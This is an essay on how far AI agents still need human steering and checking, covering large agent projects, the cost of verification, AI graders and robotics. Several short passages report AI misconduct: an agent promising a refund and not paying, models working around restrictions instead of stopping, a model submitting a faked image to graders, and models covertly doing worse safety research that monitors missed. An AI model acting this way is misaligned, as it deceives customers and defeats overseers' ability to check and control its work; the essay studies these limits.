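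Products of 2026 support Gwern's view of who chooses the steps and Drexler's view of who sets the goals. Codex, Devin and their rivals choose most of their own steps, since a programmer who had to approve each one would lose much of the benefit, but customers still decide what to build. Drexler was less accurate about the components, because companies now use one general model for very different tasks instead of a separate system for each. However, scaffolds often give each copy of the model a narrow role and end its run when the task is done, which is close to Drexler's idea of a service.

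Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to continue. That pressure could also weaken the authority that Drexler expects people to keep. A minister who picks from five options written by an AI system, and relies on its summary of their consequences, has less control than one who worked out the options. Drexler suggests that a decision-maker short of time could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". A government that routinely worked like that would leave most of the thinking to AI systems, even if people still formally approved each decision.

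By 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was treating tool-like AI as something researchers would have to build on purpose, whereas Karnofsky had expected it to arrive by default. Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but have no goals. It could be used to judge whether an agent's proposed action was too dangerous to allow.

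### What people contributed to the largest projects

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than two. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Over 11 days, dozens of Claude agents rewrote the argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

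According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the single line that states the theorem. They offered some encouragement, and Tianyi Peng, the researcher who set up the project, sent occasional instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". Closer supervision would have been impractically slow. At five minutes per theorem, human approvals alone would have taken about 2,460 hours, more than a working year.

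The agents corrected each other instead. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's plan, and the second checked the objection, agreed and abandoned its approach. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a step estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. The agents were worse at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening.

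Earlier attempts had failed, however, because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University had designed. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, from which agents can see what remains to be done. People therefore contributed most by organising the work before the successful run began, which a count of their messages would not show. The agents also adapted 106 files from other people's projects. They had a published proof to follow and Lean to reject every faulty argument, and few projects have such good guidance and such strict checking.

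Two months later, 1,000 agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 reproduced the result in 30 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how they used general tools and a shared database. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that one agent led the other 999, with no person directing them. People had already learned how to set up this job, so the second run is weaker evidence of independence than success on a new problem would have been. It does show that an agent can coordinate a very large team.

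The chain of command may have helped. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as functions with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. People in different firms or departments often have to work together as peers of this kind.

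Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, required much more steering. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and Sumner wanted it in Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that the port would have taken a small team a year, whereas Claude agents took 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but he is open about how much he did. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days.

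Two minutes after the full translation began, the agents started disrupting each other. One set aside unfinished changes in their shared folder, another brought changes back, and a reset command discarded uncommitted work. Sumner had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid these commands. Throughout the project, he preferred to fix the process that produced bad code rather than the code itself. His two big decisions were to convert everything at once and to keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He regarded everything else as "tactics". This is nearly Drexler's division of labour. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, called the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

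The project's log gives an idea of how long the agents kept going at a stretch. On 6 May, they saved 960 batches of changes between midnight and 6 a.m., none between 6 and 8, five between 8 and 9, and 458 between 9 and 10. They may have run out of tasks until Sumner got back to his desk, though a technical fault could also explain the gap.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, needed to be less involved in another large program. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes 16 agents that worked "without active human intervention" and wrote 100,000 lines of code at a cost of $20,000. They produced a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run, and it could build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini could state the goal precisely, and anyone could check whether Linux compiled. Bun had about a million automatic checks,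 but Sumner also needed code that his colleagues could maintain, which is harder to test. So the amount of steering needed seems to depend partly on how fully people can write down what they want in advance.

It can be hard to tell afterwards how much people steered an AI system's work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search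 more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. A one-line hint about where to look could matter more than hours of searching, yet be easy to miss in a log. Anthropic could answer much of Mestre's doubt by publishing every instruction the agents received and the reasons for choosing those databases.

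### Running a shop for weeks

Running a shop, unlike proving a theorem, has no set end point, so the shopkeeper has to keep deciding what to do next. In 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It looked for suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

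Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. It made a long series of small decisions, such as what to stock and when to reorder, without being told how. Its methods included promising a customer a refund and not paying it. Several newer models have come out since, so these results probably understate what agents can do now. But the simulated customers and suppliers are less troublesome than the employees who bargained for discounts in the real shop. In both tests, the researchers chose the business and told the model to make money.

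### Steps that nobody requested

In October 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude models had acted outside their instructions on real websites or software projects. Many of these actions happened during tests. In most of the cases Anthropic described, the model met a restriction while doing an assigned task and worked around it instead of stopping.

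These reports count against the idea that AI does only what people type. The agents took steps that nobody had suggested and their employers did not want, so they showed initiative in how they did their work. The reports are much weaker evidence that the agents chose their own goals. An agent that gets around a locked page to finish its assignment is still working on the assignment, as one would expect from the argument from training.

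The AES agents gave up too soon and had to be pushed, while the agents in these reports carried on when they should have stopped. Both failures come from poor judgement about when to persist, and making that judgement is a large part of steering. The reports also weaken Gwern's claim that an agent can never do worse than a tool, since these agents did not hold back when they should have. For now, people may be needed more often to restrain agents than to push them to continue.

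### Learning on the job

A better reason to think that agents will keep needing direction is that they don't learn from their work as employees do. A new employee may ask a dozen questions a day in the first week and hardly any after six months. Today's models stop changing once training ends, so an agent without notes starts its hundredth job for a firm knowing no more about the firm than it did at its first. METR's time horizons largely leave out this difference because METR compares models with newcomers.

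Notes make up for some of it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so an agent can read 100,000 tokens of notes, about the length of a novel, for 80 cents. Notes also spread faster among agents than habits do among people. Once Sumner had the forbidden commands written into the instructions, the rule applied to every agent on the project, including the 64 that later worked in parallel.

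The Fermat run suggests that a shared record can make a group of agents more productive even if none of them learns anything lasting. Anthropic credits Prove2Me's map of the theorems with reducing the effects of the agents' failing memory. The agents proved about 2,100 theorems in the first two days, or roughly 1,000 a day. They passed 10,000 on the sixth day and averaged nearly 4,000 a day from then until the eleventh. The model didn't change during the run. Later proofs could use the theorems already proved, which may explain some of the increase, although the number of agents or the difficulty of the theorems may also have changed.

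But notes can contain only what someone can put into words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who raised this objection in 2025, compared relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending the student away after a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would be good enough. Much office work is similar. An experienced editor knows which writers need firm deadlines and which ones get upset by them, but may never have written this down.

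Drexler answers that the system that learns need not be the one that does the work. A developer can collect experience from many agents and use it to train their successor, as makers of self-driving cars pool data from the road. One car's mistake can then be used to improve the whole fleet, while human drivers benefit less from each other's mistakes. This works well for skills that every customer needs, but less well for the editor's knowledge of particular writers, which belongs to one firm that may not want it in a model its competitors also use.

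Keeping a model fixed after release is partly a design choice. A company could retrain a customer's model every night on that day's work. However, training a model on a narrow stream of new material tends to damage its existing skills, and the company would have to test each new version before trusting it. Developers could in principle overcome these limits, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so. Until they do, people will have to repeat many instructions that an employee would need only once.

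### A test that separates steering from assignment

Employees receive assignments too, so an experiment would have to isolate what people add afterwards. Researchers could choose 60 projects, each lasting a few weeks, in which the obvious approach fails partway through. They would run the same agent three times on each project, with the same opening brief, and vary what a person may do after that:

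| Condition | What the person may do after the opening brief |
|---|---|
| Assignment only | Nothing |
| Encouragement | Send fixed messages such as "keep going" on a set schedule |
| Steering | Send any advice at any time |

Suppose the agent completes 20% of the projects on assignment alone, 55% with encouragement and 60% with steering. People would be supplying mostly persistence, which a timer could also supply. If the figures were 20%, 25% and 60%, people would be supplying judgement that the agent lacked. Engineers who had not seen the projects would have to build the scaffold, because otherwise its design could include their knowledge of the task. Capable people should also attempt the projects under the same three conditions, because they often need a manager's advice too and the agent should not be held to a higher standard.

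To measure learning, the researchers could keep an agent in one organisation for six months and record how much advice it needed for each comparable task. They could do the same for a new employee in the same post.

Testing whether agents can choose goals requires a different experiment. A hospital could give agents and experienced staff the same budget and broad aim, such as shortening waiting times, and ask each to propose a project. Judges would rank the proposals without knowing which came from agents, and the hospital would carry out a random selection to check the rankings. If the agents' projects did as well as the staff's, the agents' lack of ability would no longer explain why people chose the hospital's projects, though the hospital might still have good reasons to leave that decision to its staff.

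## Whether people must keep checking the results

An agent that needs no steering can still produce bad work, so someone has to check it. Srinivasan counts this need for checking among the limits of AI. The retry model in the discussion of costs included the cost of an agent's attempts but not of the time people spend checking the results, which in many jobs is far more expensive than the model calls.

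### When checking removes the gain

Let a be the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking its result, and p the share of attempts that succeed. An employer who checks every attempt and throws away the failures pays for an average of 1/p attempts and 1/p checks per good result. Each accepted result therefore costs

(a + v)/p

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, which at $120 an hour costs $960. An agent's attempt costs 3% of that, or $28.80, and half its attempts succeed. If checking were free, each success would cost $57.60. If a person needs two hours to check each attempt, v is $240 and the cost becomes

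(28.80 + 240)/0.5 = $537.60

The employer still saves 44%, but 89% of the bill is for checking. Halving the checking time would save $240 per accepted result, compared with $28.80 from halving the price of model calls.

If H is the cost of doing the task by hand, the agent saves money only when a + v is less than pH. In the example, pH is $480, which leaves $451.20 for each check, or about three and three-quarter hours. If only a quarter of the attempts succeeded, a two-hour check would bring the cost of each accepted result to $1,075.20, more than doing the task by hand. Even if model calls were free, the time needed to check an attempt, as a fraction of the time needed to do the task by hand, would have to be smaller than the fraction of attempts that succeed.

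The condition is the same for an employer who never retries and gives each failed task to a person. The average cost is then a + v + (1 − p)H, or $748.80 in the example. The saving is only 22%, but this calculation doesn't assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

Both versions assume that the checker makes no mistakes, but a weak check does the most harm when good results are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every good result and 5% of the bad ones. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 5% of the accepted results are bad. If it succeeds 3% of the time, as the half-life model predicts for tasks five times as long as its horizon, about 60% are bad. An employer therefore can't get an agent to do much longer tasks reliably by rerunning it until a result passes, unless the check is extremely good.

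### From proofs to matters of judgement

The cost of checking varies enormously between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Usual check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A program checks every step | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Code with tests | Automatic tests, then a person's review | Faults that no test covers, and code that is hard to maintain |
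| Experimental predictions | Laboratory or field trials | Chance results and flaws in the trial |
| Matters of judgement | Experts' opinions | Anything the experts overlook |

The best example of easy checking is a computer-checked proof too long for anyone to read. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how, in October, the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to write about 43.1 million lines in Lean, the language that Anthropic's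 agents used for Fermat's Last Theorem.

At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 60 working years to read the Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody has to, because Lean's kernel, a small program, tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the kernel checked every logical step of the proof. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote a line, so unless it has a bug, an agent can't get a false step past it, whether through carelessness or dishonesty.

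The kernel's checks were also stricter than those of human readers had been. While translating the published arguments, Axiom found 34 noteworthy points where the formal proof had to depart from them, as well as many small errors such as misprints and missing assumptions. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument was flawed and the project used a different one.

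People still have to check two things that the kernel can't. The easier one is which axioms the proof assumes. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the same theorem in Lean but allows an extra axiom called "omitted", which makes Lean accept any statement without a proof. That was reasonable for a project meant only to state theorems, but in a finished proof, one use of such an axiom could make the whole proof worthless. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so this check takes moments.

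It is harder to check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Suppose somebody defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group outside the families. The theorem would then be true by definition, and the kernel would accept it. Van Doorn defined most of the 26 groups explicitly, so an expert could compare each definition with the literature. This takes far less work than reading the proof, but it needs someone who knows the subject. Szeider checked OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in this way.

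AI can also help check that a formal definition matches what people meant, for example by proving that a definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, gives it the right number of elements, about 8 × 10⁵³. But if people haven't written down exactly what they meant, somebody has to ask them. Most work, such as designing a logo to suit a bakery, has no exact statement that could be written in a formal language like Lean.

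Software tests cost almost nothing to run, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, so most firms also have a programmer review each code change. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the economists could compare what changed at firms that had just adopted it with what changed at those that hadn't yet. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains only partly carried over into software output or employment. Agents shifted some of the work from writing code to reviewing it, and review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code changes needed revision.

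Experiments are slower still. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasts a mathematical proof with a prediction of what a protein does, which scientists have to test by making the protein and trying it in a living system. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that machines can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Slow experiments are one of the speed limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A more accurate model could reduce the number of experiments by proposing fewer ideas that fail, but it wouldn't remove the limit entirely.

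Work that requires judgement is often the hardest to check, because the checker may need as much skill as the worker. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and reports that judging this work took more effort than running most standard benchmarks. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. A research plan that meets two-thirds of its requirements is less than two-thirds of the way to being useful, because somebody has to work out which requirements it misses.

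### Evidence from people at work

The best-known trial of AI's effect on skilled workers is now mainly of historical interest. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took about 20% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

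METR started a larger experiment that August, with newer tools, but couldn't get a reliable answer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to stay away, so the results would understate its usefulness. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long they had spent on any one task.

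METR has since compared two models with each other instead of comparing AI with no AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that better models save people time on this task, but the work is easy to check because anyone can measure how long a program takes to run.

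The Remote Labor Index covers work that is much harder to check. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did, in fields including architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare every result with the professional's version and judge whether a paying client would accept it. According to Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report, the index contains 240 projects worth more than $144,000 in total, and half took the professional more than 11.5 hours.

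The best agent's success rate has risen steeply:

| Date | Best agent | Share of projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The latest figure comes from Anthropic's own comparison. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports it along with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Better scaffolds account for some of the rise. In July the agents had up to 24 hours for each project and could use more than 30 professional programs, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

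A higher success rate leaves more money for checking. The average project is worth about $600, and in July the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. With a 16.1% success rate, pH was about $97, so an agent that used its whole budget would have lost money even if checking had been free. At 41.3%, pH is about $248. With the same spending, that leaves $98 to check each project, which buys less than an hour at $120 an hour. Clients also check human freelancers' work, so only the extra checking is an added cost of using the agent. Still, a client who doesn't know in advance which 59% of the projects will fail has to inspect them all.

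Scientists report a similar shift from producing work to testing it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as running experiments and collecting data.

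Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. Among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking still gains five and a quarter hours. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and such estimates were badly wrong in METR's first trial. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and most of the researchers who conducted it work for Google, which sells AI.

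Usage records suggest that people check AI answers more often when checking takes more knowledge. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for more expertise. The messages can't show how often they checked an answer in the library or the laboratory, so the true rate of checking is probably higher than a third. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employs or pays all three researchers.

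### Letting AI check AI

One way to reduce the cost of checking is to have another AI system do it. If the second system costs about as much as the first, the checking cost v in the example falls from $240 to $28.80, and an accepted result costs $115.20 instead of $537.60. This works only to the extent that the two systems make different errors.

Suppose 20% of an agent's results contain an error, and a checker misses 10% of errors at random. After one check, 2% of the results contain an unnoticed error, and after a second check by a similar but independent system, 0.2% do. Now suppose the checkers share a misunderstanding that causes half the agent's errors, so they never notice those errors. After one check, 11% of the results contain an unnoticed error, and after two, 10.1% do. Adding more checkers of the same kind could not bring the figure below 10%.

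Copies of one model are likely to share many misunderstandings, and even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, tested how well AI can judge research ideas. They had language models propose hypotheses about puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 of the scientists who wrote those papers rated them. AI judges agreed only weakly with these experts, and a model trained on the experts' ratings did better. The experts may also be wrong about some of the ideas, since a rating isn't an experiment. But a laboratory that relied on ordinary AI judges would test a rather different set of ideas from the ones its own scientists would choose.

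The Remote Labor Index gives a clearer result, because its evaluators could compare AI graders with human ones on finished work. Xinzhiyuan reports that the researchers had adjusted the AI graders to match human verdicts on older models. On newer models' work, the graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about 2.5 times, although they ranked the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the model and examining its shape. The AI graders were poor at using professional software, so they failed at this for much the same reason as the AI workers, and the researchers kept their human evaluators.

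AI reviewers did help improve the work before people judged it. In the same project, a second agent inspected each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs, and the researchers credited this loop with turning extra spending into better results. An employer can use an AI reviewer this way to raise p without trusting it to make the final decision. A higher p also makes each human check more worthwhile. How much the reviewer helps depends on what the worker does with the criticism. Kapoor and Narayanan's research agents mostly responded to it with caveats.

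Errors are hardest to catch when the worker conceals them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed cases in which a model covertly did worse work on safety research. A checker's success rate on ordinary mistakes poorly predicts how often it will catch such cases, because the model may design the bad work to look good.

A checker is more useful when it has evidence or abilities that the worker lacked. For example, it might run a program on new data, open a 3D model, or look up a cited paper. Lean's kernel is an extreme example, since it shares none of a language model's misunderstandings. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it, as with the factors of an RSA number, so a weaker system can sometimes check a stronger one.

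People could then check samples to find out how often the AI checker is wrong. Suppose an agency's AI checker accepts 10,000 results a month, and each takes a person two hours to inspect. Inspecting all of them would take 20,000 hours, but inspecting a random sample of 200 would take 400. If people find two errors in the sample, the true error rate is probably between 0.1% and 3.6%. That may be good enough for product descriptions, but hardly for drug doses. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to inspect about 3,000 results in a row without finding an error. They would also have to repeat the sampling for each new model, since the graders in the Remote Labor Index went wrong when the workers changed.

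### Checks that the law requires

So far, people have checked AI's work to find errors, and they would have less reason to if it made fewer. But other checks exist because somebody has to answer for the result. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into what it says. In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and for then standing by it. Even if a model never invented a case, lawyers would still have to sign and answer for what they filed.

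European law goes further for some decisions. Under the EU's data protection law, people generally have the right not to be subject to a decision made by a computer alone if it affects them seriously, such as the refusal of a loan. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee and override them. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, two competent people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. None of these rules has an exception for systems that are accurate enough.

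A required check sets a minimum cost for a task. As a falls towards zero and p rises towards one, (a + v)/p approaches v. If a rule demands two hours of a professional's time on a task that used to take eight, AI can cut the task's cost by at most three quarters, however good it becomes. Better models could still lower the minimum if they changed what counts as a reasonable inquiry. For example, a court might one day let a lawyer use a citation checker known to be almost perfect instead of reading every case.

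Legislators, courts and insurers could remove these duties, though engineers can't, so they are contingent limits. A company that sells an agent might also remove some of them by contract, for instance by agreeing to pay for the agent's mistakes. Its customers would then have less financial reason to check its work, though they couldn't sign away the rights of a patient or a job applicant.

A check can also assign responsibility without catching many errors. If an agent's work is nearly always right, the person reviewing it may stop looking carefully, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of people who have to approve every action. A hospital could measure this by planting known errors in a small share of its AI-written discharge summaries and removing them before they reached a patient. If the doctors caught 90% of the planted errors, their reviews would be making patients safer, but if they caught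 10%, their signatures would mainly determine who was responsible when something went wrong. In that case, the hospital might still want the signatures, but it would need another way to find the errors.

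## Whether AI systems lack senses and hands of their own

A doctor who doubts an AI-written discharge summary can walk to the ward and examine the patient. Srinivasan thinks AI can do nothing similar, because it has no independent senses. More precisely, the claim is that a model has only the information about the world that its training data and inputs contain, and that somebody else chooses them. The first part is a limit in principle, which a theorem states exactly, but the second depends on how people set up a particular system.

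### What reasoning can't add

Let X be the state of something in the world, Y the data about it, and Z anything a system computes from Y alone. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The data-processing inequality is

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

To prove it, write the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

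Here I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X once Y is known. It is zero because Z comes from Y alone. The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't be larger than I(X; Y).

Suppose the bearing in a factory's water pump is equally likely to be cracked or intact, which is one bit of uncertainty. The only sensor measures the water's temperature, which is the same either way. Its readings carry no information about the crack, so a model can only guess, however long it reasons. A vibration sensor that gives the right answer 90% of the time would supply about 0.53 bits per reading. No system could be right more than 90% of the time from a single reading.

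Training data count as part of Y. A model trained on thousands of maintenance reports may have learned that such bearings usually crack after eight years, so it could do better than guessing even without a sensor, though somebody had to examine the bearings in those reports.

The inequality limits reasoning without new observations, but a system that can request another observation can get past that limit, because the new observation changes Y. If the vibration sensor's errors are independent, taking three readings and going with the majority cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The inequality also applies to people. A mechanic who sees only the temperature gauge has no more information about the crack than the model has, but can put a hand on the pump. Whether AI is worse off therefore depends on whether it can do something equivalent.

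### How a model gets eyes and hands

A scaffold can connect a model to a camera as easily as to a folder of code. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control of robot arms through five functions. "Observe" returns camera pictures and the arm's position, and "Reference" returns a demonstration of the task if available. The model uses "Act" to specify how far and in which direction to move the gripper, how to turn it, and how tightly to close it. A conventional controller carries out the movement in steps of at most a centimetre, rejects movements the joints can't make, and returns new pictures. The model then uses "Status" to check whether the task is done and "Finish" to end the run. This is the same loop as in the login repair, with pictures in place of test results, so nobody has to type in what is happening.

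Touch works the same way. On five simulated tasks, such as inserting an HDMI plug, the model succeeded in 14% of trials with cameras alone and in 50% when the scaffold also gave it the forces on the gripper as numbers. Raw images from the touch sensors raised success only to 30%. The numbers probably contained no more information than the images, so the format of the data can matter as much as the amount of information in it.

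Models can also do some of the work of connecting themselves to hardware. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 connected itself to a robot dog's camera and laser scanner. It completed four tasks in under ten minutes. A team of Anthropic employees using an older Claude model had taken 181 minutes, and another team without AI had taken 361. The older model could not do the tasks alone. A researcher still plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 could find a beach ball but couldn't nudge it back accurately.

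Language models are far too slow to control fast movement directly. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a report by the robotics company Galbot, a 30-second run of simulated walking took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. It worked only because the simulator paused during each call.

Vision-language-action models avoid this by separating slow decisions from fast ones. In the humanoid robot described in Figure's *Helix*, a slower network interprets the scene and the instruction, and condenses the result into a set of numbers. A faster network combines these numbers with the latest sensor data and issues movement commands 200 times a second. In a later version, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fast network receives input from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips,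 and sensors that track the body's position, and it controls every joint from the legs to the individual fingers. Developers typically train such networks on recordings of tasks to teach them which movements should follow which sensor readings.

General models can make a similar division by writing software. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote a control program that sent positions to two robot arms 30 times a second, while the model only planned the next one to three seconds. It always identified the right objects, but carrying out the movements remained the bottleneck. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that the model did better when it chose where the robot's hand should go and left the joint angles to a lower-level controller.

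### Robots and drones in unfamiliar places

The strongest result from real homes comes from Figure, which sent robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 houses and flats they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (爱范儿, 2026) counts 237 successes in 420 trials and describes the evaluation as blind.

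腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, so nobody stepped in during the 237 successes. However, the robots had already learned the three chores elsewhere, so only the rooms and objects were new to them. Figure also ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in the results because it sells robots.

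General language models are improving quickly at controlling robots, but very unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models five practice attempts at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. It let them keep their notes and code, then tested them in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and played a toy piano and used an abacus perfectly. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

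Real robots are harder still. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, and that each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. Playground, which sells evaluations, estimates that the success rate would reach nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, but only about one in four at the pace of the past two years. The higher estimate extrapolates from only three months of progress.

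Drone-Bench helps to identify which part of a physical task a model can't do. Andon Labs built it to test whether a model can make a drone find and follow a particular person in an office, and Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes the results. The benchmark divides the job into five parts:

1. Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a map of obstacles.
2. Work out the drone's position from its current view.
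3. Plan a route between rooms and fly it.
4. Recognise the person from a reference photo.
5. Keep the person in view at a steady distance.

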